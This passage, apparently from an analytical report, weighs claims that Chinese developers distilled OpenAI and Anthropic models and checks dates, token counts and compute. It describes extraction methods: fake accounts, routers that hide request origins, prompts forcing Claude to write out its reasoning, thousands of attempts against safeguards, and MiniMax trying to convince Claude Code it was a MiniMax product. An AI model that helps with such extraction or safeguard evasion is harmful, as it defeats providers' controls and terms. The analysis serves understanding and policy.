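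DeepSeek says V3-Base's knowledge ends in July 2024, two months before OpenAI launched o1. If that is right, the web pages in its training data could have contained ordinary ChatGPT answers but not o1's reasoning.

DeepSeek says it used its own models in post-training. R1-Zero, an earlier model trained with RL alone, wrote the first reasoning traces. Human annotators rewrote some of them in a more conversational style, a language model extended that style to the rest, and V3 polished the results. V3 also judged answers that simple rules could not check, while an older DeepSeek model wrote test cases for programming problems.

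This account has gaps. DeepSeek reused part of V3's fine-tuning data for R1's general skills without tracing the source of every answer, and it does not name the model that extended the annotators' style. Its statement about web pages and e-books covers only pretraining.

Peer review could not close these gaps, because a reviewer can test whether a method is plausible but cannot establish that nobody used additional data. Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist who reviewed the paper, told Science News in *A look under the hood of DeepSeek's AI models* that DeepSeek "basically showed its hand", which lets others verify and improve its algorithms. A later commentary, described in *Why Did I Criticize That AI Paper*, criticizes the paper for disclosing its training data opaquely and for being hard to reproduce.

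### OpenAI's memo of February 2026

On 12 February 2026 OpenAI sent the House committee a memo accusing DeepSeek of "ongoing efforts to free-ride" on American developers' work, according to a Reuters report in The News, *OpenAI warns US lawmakers over DeepSeek AI threat*. FDD describes the memo as publicly released.

This time OpenAI described the methods in more detail. According to Just Security, it said that DeepSeek employees had developed ways around its access restrictions to collect model outputs systematically. It said they reached its models through third-party routers, which pass requests on and can hide where they come from. FDD adds that OpenAI also pointed to unauthorised resellers. Bloomberg's report, as summarised by OODA Loop, quotes the phrase "new, obfuscated methods".

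OpenAI accused others more cautiously. The Deep View's *OpenAI, Google sound alarm on model cloning* (2026) reports OpenAI's claim that Chinese developers and university laboratories were using its models in ways that would be "highly beneficial" for creating competitors through distillation. In that claim, OpenAI described what the outputs would be useful for but did not allege that anyone had trained a model on them.

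John Moolenaar, the committee's Republican chairman, went further than OpenAI. In a statement quoted in Taipei Times (2026), he said Chinese companies would keep exploiting American models "just like when they ripped off OpenAI to build DeepSeek".

For outsiders, the memo mostly adds new descriptions of the alleged conduct, though FDD presents it as new evidence. OpenAI did not publish the account records or the collected outputs, or match them to anything in DeepSeek's training data. Anthropic published counts of accounts and exchanges for its own allegations the same month, but OpenAI gave no comparable figures for DeepSeek.

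Much of the activity also happened too late to explain R1, since FDD dates it to the year before the memo, after R1 had come out. If OpenAI is right, DeepSeek was willing to evade OpenAI's restrictions in 2025, which makes earlier evasion more believable. But that would not show how much OpenAI output went into R1, which was already finished.

Reuters describes distillation as an older, stronger model evaluating a newer model's answers. This is the grading described in OpenAI's 2025 letter, not training on a teacher model's answers. Readers of the two accounts could easily think OpenAI had made one claim when it had made at least two.

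### The agencies' findings and the problem of dates

The US government gave its own account in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (NSA, CISA and FBI, September 2026). The agencies allege that DeepSeek has run an organised campaign since at least late 2024 to generate training data for its models, including R1, and that it targeted reasoning and particular fields of knowledge to save on compute and research.

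The agencies name six Chinese companies, which together extracted "billions of tokens across millions of exchanges/requests", but do not give DeepSeek's share. Their findings on DeepSeek contain no account records or sample outputs, and no explanation of how the agencies know which data went into which model. They may have intelligence that they cannot publish, but without it their confidence is hard to assess.

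They list twelve models that DeepSeek supposedly distilled "between late 2024 and mid-2025" to train R1 and V3. The models' release dates show a serious problem with this list.

| Models on the agencies' list | Release | Available before R1 came out? |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, GPT-4o | March 2023, May 2024 | Yes |
| "GPT-4 Mini" | July 2024 if this means GPT-4o mini, April 2025 if GPT-4.1 mini | Unclear |
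| "GPT-4 Nano" | April 2025, if this means GPT-4.1 nano | No |
| Claude 3.7, Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview, Gemini 2.5 Flash Preview | February to May 2025 | No |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | No |
| GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 | August 2025 | No |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | No |

At most three of the twelve models could have contributed to either the original V3 or the January 2025 release of R1. GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 fall outside the agencies' stated period, unless "mid-2025" extends to the end of September.

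The agencies may have meant later versions of R1 and V3, since DeepSeek kept those names for updated models, including a new R1 in mid-2025. FDD mentions claims by some AI developers that this update drew on Google's Gemini models, and the two Gemini previews on the list came out early enough for that. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 came out too late for that update and could have contributed only to still later models such as V3.2, whose final version DeepSeek released in December 2025. However, the agencies describe R1 as "released in early 2025", which suggests they meant the original.

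The list may also contain an error. Someone may have combined all the American models that DeepSeek used over a longer period and listed them under its two best-known products. Names such as "GPT-4 Nano", which OpenAI never used for a product, suggest loose editing. Such an error would make the agencies' statement about which data trained which model unreliable, though the campaign could still have happened. No public evidence shows which explanation is right.

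Under either explanation, the nine later models are not evidence about the original R1. The remaining models are unlikely sources of its reasoning. GPT-4o scored far too low on AIME to have taught R1 to solve most of the exam's problems, although it could have supplied ordinary answers or graded R1's answers.

The agencies' list does not include any version of o1, OpenAI's main reasoning model before R1's release, even though OpenAI's letter to the House committee concerned reasoning outputs. The agencies may have had reasons to omit o1, but their published findings do not corroborate OpenAI's most important claim.

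### What the $5.6 million figure covers

The agencies call DeepSeek's "publicly quoted training costs of $5.6M" misleading because the figure excludes "the true cost" of distilled data. They raise this while discussing R1, but the figure comes from DeepSeek's technical report on V3. DeepSeek estimated what the chip time for V3's final training would have cost at a rental price of $2 per chip per hour. The table adds DeepSeek's later figures for R1.

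| Work | Hours on Nvidia H800 chips | Cost at $2 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining V3 | 2,664,000 | $5,328,000 |
| Extending V3 to longer inputs | 119,000 | $238,000 |
| Post-training V3 | 5,000 | $10,000 |
| **V3 total** | **2,788,000** | **$5,576,000** |
| Training R1-Zero | 101,000 | $202,000 |
| Creating the fine-tuning samples | 5,000 | $10,000 |
| Training R1 | 41,000 | $82,000 |
| **V3 and R1 together** | **2,935,000** | **$5,870,000** |

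The chip-hours for R1 are at least consistent with DeepSeek's description of the work. DeepSeek reports using 512 chips for about 198 hours to train R1-Zero, or about 101,000 chip-hours, and for about 80 hours to train R1, or about 41,000 chip-hours.

These figures leave out most of the cost of building an AI company. DeepSeek's V3 report expressly excludes earlier research and experiments. The figures also omit salaries, chip purchases and preliminary experiments for R1 on older A100 chips. The House committee cites initial funding of $420 million from High-Flyer, the investment firm founded by DeepSeek's founder. It also cites an estimate by the analysis firm SemiAnalysis that DeepSeek had at least 60,000 Nvidia chips, including 10,000 H800s. If that estimate is right, the H800s alone could have done all the training counted for V3 in less than twelve days. The $5.6 million is therefore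 a believable cost for one training run, but a very poor guide to what DeepSeek spent to reach that point.

The agencies are right that the figure doesn't include the cost of bought data, but that cost would probably be small. If DeepSeek had bought all 4.3 billion tokens of R1's fine-tuning set from o1 at the list price of $60 per million output tokens, it would have paid about $260,000. Buying four answers for each one it kept would have cost about $1 million. The agencies also say that Chinese companies cut such costs by sharing premium subscriptions.

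The "true cost" may instead mean what OpenAI spent developing the teacher model. If DeepSeek copied the outputs, it benefited from that spending and OpenAI could fairly complain, but the expense was OpenAI's, so DeepSeek did not leave it out of its own accounts.

As with the small student models, distillation could have saved DeepSeek little beyond post-training. DeepSeek pretrained V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens. Ten billion tokens of distilled text would be less than 0.1% of that, and ten billion is a generous reading of the agencies' "billions" even for all six companies together.

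In a later letter to the Commerce Department, the House Select Committee on the CCP gave another reason for DeepSeek's progress, writing that technical support from Nvidia had allowed the company to "dramatically improve R1". Both explanations could be true, but the more DeepSeek gained from better engineering, the less of its progress distillation would explain.

### How much of R1's performance distillation could explain

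R1-Zero is the best way to bound the answer. DeepSeek reports that it trained this model from V3-Base using only problems and automatic checks of its answers, with no reasoning examples from any other model. The table compares R1-Zero with two later stages and with o1. All figures are percentages except the Codeforces ratings, and AlpacaEval measures how often a judge model prefers an answer.

| Test | R1-Zero | V3-Base after fine-tuning on a few thousand traces | Finished R1 | o1 |
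|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 77.9 | 59.0 | 79.8 | 79.2 |
| MATH-500 | 95.9 | 94.2 | 97.3 | 96.4 |
| GPQA Diamond | 75.8 | 66.1 | 71.5 | 75.7 |
| LiveCodeBench | 50.0 | 57.5 | 65.9 | 63.4 |
| Codeforces | 1444 | 1534 | 2029 | 2061 |
| AlpacaEval 2.0 | 24.7 | 50.1 | 87.6 | not given |

R1-Zero's score on AIME rose from 15.6% to within two points of the finished R1's. If DeepSeek's account is accurate, R1 could have reached nearly all of its maths performance without copied reasoning traces, and R1-Zero was better than R1 at graduate-level science.

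Outside help could have played a larger part in programming and general writing, where R1 improved greatly after the R1-Zero stage. Most of the skills that the agencies say DeepSeek distilled are also in this area, including legal work, question answering, creative writing and acting as an assistant. Competition maths, R1's best-known strength, is not among them. OpenAI's claim about grading could also matter here, because much of the last jump on AlpacaEval came in a round of RL that used a model trained to score helpfulness. DeepSeek says V3 supplied the judgements for that scoring model, but an OpenAI model could have done the same job.

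All of this depends on DeepSeek's own account of how it trained R1-Zero. Anyone can check the scores using the published weights, but these don't include a record of the training data. Suspicion is also reasonable because, as the second column shows, a few thousand traces were enough to raise V3-Base from 15.6% to 59.0% on AIME. DeepSeek says that R1-Zero produced those traces, but traces extracted from o1 might have had a similar effect, and so few queries would be easy to hide.

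DeepSeek's RL run on a 7B maths model, which reached 22.3% on AIME, partly answers this doubt. Alibaba had released the base model, Qwen2-Math-7B, in August 2024, before o1 existed, so it could not have been trained on o1's reasoning. Alibaba's own post-trained version scored only 7.9%. RL can therefore produce some of this skill without a reasoning model to copy. But the result is far below R1's, and this experiment also comes from DeepSeek.

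The public evidence does not show how much, if any, of R1's performance came from distillation. V3-Base was probably trained on some OpenAI-generated text, as DeepSeek admits, but nobody has measured the effect. DeepSeek staff may plausibly have also collected OpenAI's outputs in breach of its terms before R1 came out, but the only public evidence is OpenAI's description and an official list with the wrong dates. The claim that distillation explains R1's mathematical reasoning has the least support. To establish it, OpenAI would have to publish dated records of what DeepSeek extracted, and someone would have to find that text in DeepSeek's training data or show that R1 could not have reached its scores without it.

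## The 2026 campaigns against Claude

OpenAI never published figures for what it says DeepSeek took, but Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, did so for its own complaint. In three disclosures between February and September 2026, it named Chinese developers and counted their exchanges with Claude. An exchange is apparently one request and its answer, though Anthropic doesn't define the term. The counts come from Anthropic's own records, and no outsider has published a check of them.

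### The three disclosures

The first report on the campaigns, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (23 February 2026), attributes more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, made through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, to DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax. Anthropic says the accounts broke its terms of use and its regional restrictions, under which it does not sell access to Claude in China or to Chinese companies' subsidiaries abroad.

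In a letter of 10 June to Tim Scott and Elizabeth Warren, the senior Republican and Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee, Anthropic alleged that operators affiliated with Alibaba and its Qwen laboratory had generated more than 28.8 million exchanges with Claude through almost 25,000 fraudulent accounts. Reuters saw the letter, and Freifeld (2026) reported this main claim in *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities*.

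The third was Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), a threat report published in September. It has counts for five developers, including Zhipu, which uses the name Z.ai abroad, and the phone maker Xiaomi. Anthropic again accused MiniMax, and it also accused the Chinese AI company SenseTime, but it gave no counts for either.

| Developer | Disclosure | Period | Exchanges |
|---|---|---|---|
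| MiniMax | February | not given | over 13 million |
| Moonshot AI | February | not given | over 3.4 million |
| DeepSeek | February | not given | over 150,000 |
| Alibaba | June | 22 April to 5 June | over 28.8 million |
| Alibaba | September | May to July | over 151 million |
| Moonshot AI | September | May to July | over 23 million |
| DeepSeek | September | 14 days in July | over 12.1 million |
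| Zhipu | September | 17 days in June and July | over 3.4 million |
| Xiaomi | September | 20 days in March and April | over 400,000 |

The five September counts total about 190 million. The two Alibaba counts can't simply be added, because 36 of the 45 days covered by the June letter also fall within the September period. If Anthropic counted the same way both times, Alibaba's total from 22 April to the end of July was between 151 and 180 million.

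The two counts are also hard to reconcile on daily volume. The June figure works out at 640,000 exchanges a day. If it included everything Alibaba did up to 5 June, at least 122 million exchanges must have followed in the next eight weeks, or about 2.2 million a day. This is possible, since Anthropic reports a peak of nearly 3 million a day, but Alibaba would have had to stay fairly close to that peak throughout. Alternatively, Anthropic may have later recognised earlier traffic as Alibaba's. Anthropic doesn't explain the difference.

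An exchange is also not always a training example. According to Anthropic, DeepSeek, like Moonshot, secretly forwarded some of its customers' requests to Claude and presented the answers as its own model's. One such customer was working with data from an agency linked to Russia's defence ministry, and the forwarded requests exposed live passwords to a government database. DeepSeek's 12.1 million exchanges may therefore include many ordinary customer requests. Forwarding also reduced the load on DeepSeek's chips, which matters to a company short of hardware, although Anthropic describes the practice mainly as a way to collect training data.

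### What the developers wanted from Claude

Claude's reasoning was the most common target. Anthropic says Alibaba attached a fixed instruction to each request that made Claude write out its reasoning before the answer, then turned the saved text into examples for supervised fine-tuning. In the campaign disclosed in February, DeepSeek asked Claude to reconstruct the reasoning behind a finished answer. The reconstruction might differ from Claude's original reasoning, but a student model can still learn from any sound reasoning that leads to a correct answer.

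Coding and tool use came next, and MiniMax concentrated on these. Alibaba also sought skill at long tasks and at writing kernels, the low-level programs that carry out calculations on a chip. Better kernels let the same chips do more work, so this skill is especially valuable to a company under chip controls. The record of a coding session contains the teacher model's commands, their results and the teacher's corrections, and the student model learns to predict the teacher's next action.

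As described earlier, such records don't cover situations the student gets into through its own mistakes. Xiaomi allegedly solved part of this problem by taking conversations and coding sessions that real users had held with its MiMo models and replaying them through Claude. Claude's responses then applied to situations that Xiaomi's own model had produced. Anthropic suspects that Xiaomi launched MiMo-V2-Pro with a free trial to gather such sessions, because most of the replaying began as the trial was ending.

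Anthropic says DeepSeek had Claude score answers against rubrics, which list what a good answer should contain. Developers can use such scores for reinforcement learning on tasks whose answers can't be checked automatically. Unlike a worked solution, a score applies directly to the student model's own attempt, but the developer has to generate all those attempts on its own chips.

RL also needs a supply of tasks, and Anthropic says Zhipu had Claude write them, along with solutions and tests. Over ten days, Zhipu also passed 770,609 exchanges through a step that used Claude to clean up reasoning already extracted from Claude. Anthropic says this cleaning made up most of Zhipu's traffic in that period, so the count may include the same material more than once.

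Before releasing its GLM-5.3 model, Zhipu allegedly also tried to extract hacking skills from American models. It built practice challenges from public data on software vulnerabilities, collected solutions from another American company's best model and had Claude Opus 4.6 grade them. Anthropic says Zhipu had first tried Claude Fable, a newer and more capable model, but gave up because of its safeguards. This account makes Anthropic's product look good, but if it is accurate, Zhipu continued the campaign against weaker targets.

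Some of the alleged use was engineering work rather than distillation. Alibaba used Claude to build software for its own model development and to research model designs, while SenseTime used it to launch and monitor training runs. Claude's output sped up each company's research without becoming training data.

### How much text this could be

Anthropic gives no token counts, so the estimates below assume that each exchange produced 1,000 to 5,000 tokens of output. A single step by a coding agent may produce only a few hundred tokens, while DeepSeek's reasoning samples averaged more than 5,000.

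| Text | Tokens | Compared with R1's fine-tuning set |
|---|---|---|
| The 1,000 examples used for s1 | about 5 million | 0.001 times |
| DeepSeek's exchanges, February count | 0.15–0.75 billion | 0.03–0.17 times |
| R1's fine-tuning set | 4.3 billion | 1 |
| MiniMax's exchanges, February count | 13–65 billion | 3–15 times |
| Alibaba's exchanges, September count | 151–755 billion | 35–175 times |
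| Pretraining data for Qwen2.5 | 18 trillion | 4,200 times |
| Pretraining data for Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.5-Pro | 27 trillion | 6,300 times |

The last figure comes from The Standard's *Xiaomi open sources MiMo V25 Pro model under MIT license topping benchmarks*. Alibaba's exchanges would make a very large post-training set, but they are only 1–4% of the size of the Qwen2.5 pretraining data. Even the smallest campaign Anthropic counted, DeepSeek's in the February disclosure, had 150 times as many exchanges as s1 had examples, so a low count doesn't necessarily mean a small benefit.

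Much of this text probably never reached a student model, because developers discard wrong and unreadable answers and some requests fail. According to Anthropic, one laboratory tested more than 12,000 ways of extracting Claude's reasoning, and safeguards stopped the vast majority.

These estimates are also much higher than the "billions of tokens" that the NSA, CISA and FBI say six Chinese companies took from several American models. If that meant ten billion tokens, Alibaba's 151 million exchanges alone would average at most 66 tokens each, far too short for reasoning traces. Either the agencies gave a very loose minimum or they counted less of the traffic than these estimates cover.

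### Whether extraction depends on chips

Anthropic used the February disclosure to defend chip controls. *Are China's 'AI tigers' cheating?* (Liu, 2026) reports that DeepSeek's rise had led some people to conclude that the controls had failed. Anthropic replied that Chinese progress depends "in significant part" on capabilities taken from American models, and that large-scale extraction requires advanced chips. On this argument, restricting chips would limit both ordinary training and distillation.

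The second claim is doubtful for the collection stage, because Claude's answers run on the chips of Anthropic and its cloud partners. The distiller needs only ordinary computers to send requests and store text. Fine-tuning takes more, but not a great deal. MiMo-V2.5-Pro has 42 billion active weights, and one pass over 151 billion tokens with a model of that size would take

$$C \approx 6 \times (4.2 \times 10^{10}) \times (1.51 \times 10^{11}) \approx 3.8 \times 10^{22}\ \text{FLOP}$$

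At the working rate used earlier, a thousand chips would finish in a little over a day, or in five and a half days if the exchanges averaged 5,000 tokens. Pretraining the same model on 27 trillion tokens would take them more than six months.

Anthropic has a better case if "extraction" includes everything needed to turn the text into a competitive model. The Frontier Model Forum's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), an industry body's brief, lists the number of outputs and the compute available for training as two factors that determine what the student model can do. Chip controls can limit the student's pretraining and any large RL run that uses Claude as a grader, but they do very little to limit how many answers a company can collect from Claude.

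### How Anthropic identifies a laboratory

Requests sent through a reseller don't identify the company behind them. In February Anthropic said it had attributed each campaign "with high confidence" by matching IP addresses, request metadata, and signs of shared infrastructure. In some cases, other companies had seen the same users on their own platforms. DeepSeek's accounts had identical traffic patterns and shared payment methods, and Anthropic says it used their request metadata to trace them to specific researchers.

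In MiniMax's case, Anthropic compared the timing of the traffic with the company's public product plans. Anthropic says it detected the campaign before MiniMax released the model it was training. When Anthropic launched a new Claude model in the meantime, MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to the new model within 24 hours. This is consistent with distillation, but an ordinary customer might also switch quickly to a better model.

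Resellers make attribution harder. One network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed distillation with requests from unrelated customers, so the number of accounts is a poor guide to how many a laboratory controlled. In the September report, some accounts in one of Alibaba's two main pools also forwarded requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi. Anthropic would have to attribute requests individually rather than by account to avoid counting other companies' traffic as Alibaba's, and it doesn't explain how it did so.

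It is also unclear how Anthropic knows what happened to the answers afterwards. It states that Alibaba used them for Qwen 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7, which API traffic records alone would not normally show. One plausible explanation is that Anthropic saw code describing where the data went, since Alibaba used Claude on its internal systems and SenseTime had Claude write its distillation software.

Outsiders can't test most of these claims, because Anthropic published example prompts but no account records or request logs that they could match to a company. *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models* (2026), by SCSP, a Washington think tank that favours a firm response, describes the February and June figures as allegations by the provider that nobody has independently verified. The US agencies accuse five of the seven developers in Anthropic's September report, which gives the report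 some support. But the agencies may have relied partly on Anthropic's information, so the two accounts may not be independent.

Anthropic has a good deal at stake because the accused companies compete with it for customers. *Anthropic's Alibaba fight raises a trillion-dollar question for IPO* (Osmonbekov, 2026) connects the dispute to Anthropic's stock-market listing and to whether it can defend its lead against Chinese rivals. Anthropic also wants Congress to make it easier for American laboratories to share information about threats, close loopholes in Chinese access to chips, and penalise distillers, according to the June letter quoted in *Anthropic, fighting lawsuits over alleged copying of song lyrics, accuses Alibaba* (Music Business Worldwide, 2026). These interests don't make its counts false. An inflated count would be risky for a company about to face investors, and only Anthropic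 has the logs. But it also chose the periods, the definition of an exchange and which cases to publish.

### The replies from China

The companies have said very little. Alibaba did not immediately respond to Reuters in June. It had not responded to the state-run Global Times either, Chen and Zhang (2026) reported in *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*. They quoted Tian Feng, who called the allegation an attempt to "kick away the ladder" and said distillation is widely used. Tian formerly headed a research institute at SenseTime, which Anthropic accused three months later. Moonshot has denied that its July model, Kimi K3, owes its performance to distillation, according to DW (2026).

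CSET's *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question* (2026) translates the Chinese Commerce Ministry's first reply, made after the United States threatened sanctions over Kimi K3. The ministry said that the accusations had no evidence or legal basis, and that Washington had ignored the very short interval between American and Chinese releases. That interval is weak evidence against the accusations, since fine-tuning can take only days.

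The ministry also complained of a double standard, because American companies distil Chinese models. It raised this again on 9 September, the day after the US agencies published their findings. Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026) reports that the ministry called distillation a neutral technique and promised "resolute countermeasures" if Washington acts against Chinese companies. The ministry also accused the security agencies of intervening on behalf of private companies, according to The National Law Review's *China's Commerce Ministry Rejects U.S. Accusations of "Industrial-Scale" AI Distillation* (2026).

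The double-standard argument is a good reply to American officials who talk as if distillation were wrong in itself. It is a weaker reply to Anthropic, which accepts distillation as a legitimate method but objects to using fake accounts and breaking terms of service. A company that distils a Chinese open-weight model under a permissive licence does neither. The ministry's replies, as CSET and Xinhua report them, do not address the alleged fake accounts.

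DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.ai did not immediately respond to questions about the agencies' findings, according to AP's *China Hits Back at US Claims of 'Malicious' AI Distillation* (2026).

### Is distillation the core of these companies' work?

The NSA, CISA and FBI make a much broader claim than Anthropic. They call distillation the "critical core" of AI development at the six companies they name, and say the Chinese government "likely" knew about it. They infer distillation's importance from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns, but a company can collect a lot of text and gain only a little from it. Only the developers could measure the gain, by training the same model without the distilled data and comparing the two.

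Their findings on individual companies are brief:

- Alibaba distilled Claude models and GPT-5 in late 2025 to improve programming, customer service dialogue and the creation of images and characters.
- StepFun, which Anthropic has not accused, used nine Anthropic and OpenAI models between late 2025 and early 2026 to improve the coding and agentic skills of its Step 4 model.
- Z.ai had distilled billions of tokens of GPT-5.5 data by mid-2026.
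- MiniMax drew on Claude and Gemini models in late 2025 to improve its M2 model. It also used Anthropic's programming tool, Claude Code, for its own software, and tried to trick it into believing that it was a MiniMax product.

The MiniMax entry, like the DeepSeek one, has a problem with dates. The agencies list Gemini 3 Pro among M2's sources, but M2 came out in October 2025 and Google released Gemini 3 Pro in November, so Gemini 3 Pro could only have helped a later version.

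Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese academic papers, patents, corporate disclosures, job advertisements and government documents. Its report, in The Straits Times, describes how distillation has moved from university experiments into industry, where companies write software to automate it and specialist workers prepare the data. Alibaba researchers, for example, explained in an April 2025 paper how they trained smaller Qwen models on text that two OpenAI models, GPT-4 and GPT-4o, had written for them in non-Chinese languages. They improved and graded this text before they used it. This is better evidence than an accusation because the researchers were describing their own work. It shows that distillation is common, but not how much it has contributed to the leading models.

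In its documents, the government encourages distillation as a way to spread cheap AI through industry, but it doesn't instruct anyone to distil American models. According to one of Reuters' sources, Chinese developers have recently asked the industry regulator how to distinguish ordinary use of a foreign model from organised collection. That suggests they consider some of their own practices risky.

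Reuters' sources disagree about how much distillation matters. A US official said Washington believes industrial-scale distillation is the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' work called it one factor alongside advances in engineering, algorithms, data and model design. Neither side gave Reuters a measurement, and each would obviously prefer its own explanation to be true.

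The campaigns against Claude came too late to explain most of China's catching up before 2025. In SCSP's plot of the best American and Chinese models on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines more than 50 benchmarks, the gap shrank from about 26 points in September 2023 to about 3 in January 2025, when R1 came out. According to the agencies' findings on individual companies, only DeepSeek's campaign had begun by then. The gap grew to about 9 points by November 2025, even though several more companies were allegedly distilling American models by that time. It might have grown further without distillation.

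## Kimi K3 and the problem of proving distillation

On 16 July 2026 the Beijing developer Moonshot AI launched Kimi K3, and published the weights later that month. US officials allege that Moonshot trained K3 on data from Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, which had come out only five weeks before the launch. If they are right, Moonshot used both ways around chip controls, distilling a closed American model and then releasing the result as open weights.

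### What Moonshot released

Moonshot AI's launch post, *Kimi K3* (2026), describes a model with 2.8 trillion weights, of which 104 billion are active for any one token. Nearly every layer contains 896 small sub-networks, called experts, and the model uses 16 of them for each token. K3 handles images as well as text and can take in about a million tokens at once. Moonshot released the weights under its own Kimi K3 License rather than a standard open-source license.

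After pretraining, Moonshot fine-tuned the model on examples and then trained it with reinforcement learning. *Dissecting the Kimi K3 Technical Report*, a commentary, explains that Moonshot trained nine versions, one for each combination of three fields (general, agentic and coding) and three levels of reasoning effort. Training and evaluation used 51.2 million sandboxes, isolated virtual machines where a model can try things out safely.

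Moonshot then distilled the nine versions into one. In this method the student writes its own answers, and each token $y_t$ earns a reward that depends on how probable the teacher finds it. In simplified form, with extreme values cut off, the reward is

$$r_t = \log\frac{\pi_{\text{teacher}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{student}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}$$

Claude is very unlikely to have been a teacher at this stage, because API customers generally can't see the token probabilities that the formula requires. The fine-tuning examples used earlier could have included text from Claude.

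The table compares K3 with Fable 5 and an older Claude model, using scores from Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* model card. Moonshot ran some of the tests itself and took other scores from public leaderboards. All figures are percentages or points out of 100.

| Test | Kimi K3 | Claude Fable 5 | Claude Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond (graduate science) | 93.5 | 92.6 | 91.0 |
| Humanity's Last Exam, without tools (expert questions in many fields) | 43.5 | 53.3 | 49.8 |
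| CritPt (research-level science) | 23.4 | 28.6 | 20.9 |
| DeepSWE (software engineering) | 67.5 | 70.0 | 59.0 |
| FrontierSWE (software engineering) | 81.2 | 86.6 | 66.7 |
| SWE-Marathon (long software projects) | 42.0 | 35.0 | 40.0 |
| BrowseComp (finding obscure facts online) | 91.2 | 88.0 | 84.3 |
| OSWorld 2.0 (operating a computer) | 58.3 | 66.1 | 55.7 |

Fable 5 leads on six of the card's nine coding tests, and Moonshot acknowledges that K3 trails it overall. K3's win on SWE-Marathon is doubtful because on 35% of those tasks Fable 5 hit a "fallback", which apparently means a weaker model took over. K3 is much cheaper, though, at $15 per million output tokens compared with Fable 5's $50, according to Fortune's *Moonshot's Kimi K3 pushes Chinese AI into Fable-level territory* (2026).

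### The allegations

Within days of the launch, Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, accused Moonshot of building an internal platform to distill American models at scale. He said the platform could switch quickly between access routes to avoid detection, according to The Insider's Russian-language article *Белый дом обвинил китайских создателей самой мощной открытой ИИ-модели Kimi K3*. He also alleged that Moonshot had bought servers with Nvidia's restricted GB300 chips and had used such chips in Thailand.

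If Moonshot pretrained K3 on GB300s, as claimed, part of the model's success came from advanced American hardware, and K3 is weaker evidence that distillation can replace chips. Using the chips in Thailand would not necessarily have broken any rule, because US controls did not yet cover remote access.

In September the NSA, CISA and FBI wrote that Moonshot had extracted "significant" Fable 5 data to train K3, as part of a campaign that began by mid-2025. They don't explain whether "significant" refers to the amount of data or to its effect. Their list of 18 models that Moonshot supposedly distilled is as loosely edited as their list for DeepSeek. It includes one Google model twice, as Nano Banana and as Gemini 2.5 Flash-Image. It also includes GPT-oss-20b, an open-weight model that OpenAI released under a permissive licence, so training on its output would probably not be unauthorised.

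Anthropic attributed more than 23 million exchanges from May to July to Moonshot, but that count covers Claude generally, so it doesn't show how many involved Fable 5. Anthropic had already described Moonshot's methods in February. According to a summary of that account on gu-log (2026), a personal blog, Moonshot used hundreds of fake accounts to collect Claude's answers on coding, tool use, data analysis and computer vision, and later tried to reconstruct its reasoning traces. Anthropic said that request metadata matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. If outsiders could see that metadata, it would be good evidence of who sent the requests, but it would not show which model Moonshot trained on the answers.

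### Moonshot's explanation

Moonshot denies that K3 owes its performance to distillation, and its technical report emphasizes a new design. A standard language model compares each token with every earlier one, so doubling the length of the text roughly quadruples the computation for this step. Three out of four layers in K3 instead keep a fixed-size running summary of the earlier text, a method Moonshot calls Kimi Delta Attention. A second change lets later layers retrieve results directly from much earlier ones.

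Moonshot reports that these and other changes made K3 about 2.5 times as efficient as its predecessor K2, so it needs about 40% as much compute to reach the same performance. K3 also has 3.2 times as many active weights, according to a summary of the *Kimi K3* technical report. If Moonshot used the same number of pretraining tokens for both, K3's effective pretraining compute was about eight times K2's (3.2 × 2.5). One would expect an increase that large to produce a much better model, whether or not Moonshot distilled Claude.

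But the abstract of *Kimi K3* (2026) credits the 2.5-fold gain partly to "refined training and data recipes". The figure therefore combines the effects of the new design and better data, which could include another model's answers. As with R1, the published weights don't settle what the developer trained the model on.

*AI experts blast US claims of 'IP theft' by Moonshot's Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) reports that several AI researchers rejected the US claim for lack of evidence, and that some pointed to K3's technical innovations. In *On Kimi K3*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz says he thinks distillation from Claude, probably largely from Fable, clearly contributed to K3 but is nowhere near the whole explanation. He also notes that a preliminary, unofficial score on the Epoch Capabilities Index puts K3 exactly on the existing trend for Chinese models. If that score holds up, there is no sudden jump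 for distillation from Fable 5 to explain, although earlier distillation may have helped produce the trend.

### What the dates allow

Fable 5 came out on 9 June, went offline on 12 June and returned around 1 July. Moonshot could therefore have had access to it for about three days in June and about two weeks in July before launching K3.

That is far too short for pretraining. If Moonshot used 27 trillion tokens, as Xiaomi did for MiMo-V2.5-Pro, then

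$$C_{\text{pretraining}} \approx 6 \times (1.04 \times 10^{11}) \times (2.7 \times 10^{13}) \approx 1.7 \times 10^{25}\ \text{FLOP}$$

Ten thousand chips would need about seven weeks at the working rate used earlier, and Moonshot still had to do all the post-training. Moonshot also says that an early version of K3 did most of the team's kernel optimisation late in the model's development, so a working version existed some time before the launch.

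Collecting enough text for fine-tuning would have been easy. Anthropic's count for Moonshot averages 250,000 exchanges a day. Three days at that rate would give 750,000, almost as many as the samples DeepSeek used to train its six small models. If each ran to 5,000 tokens, one pass over them would take

$$C_{\text{fine-tuning}} \approx 6 \times (1.04 \times 10^{11}) \times (3.75 \times 10^{9}) \approx 2.3 \times 10^{21}\ \text{FLOP}$$

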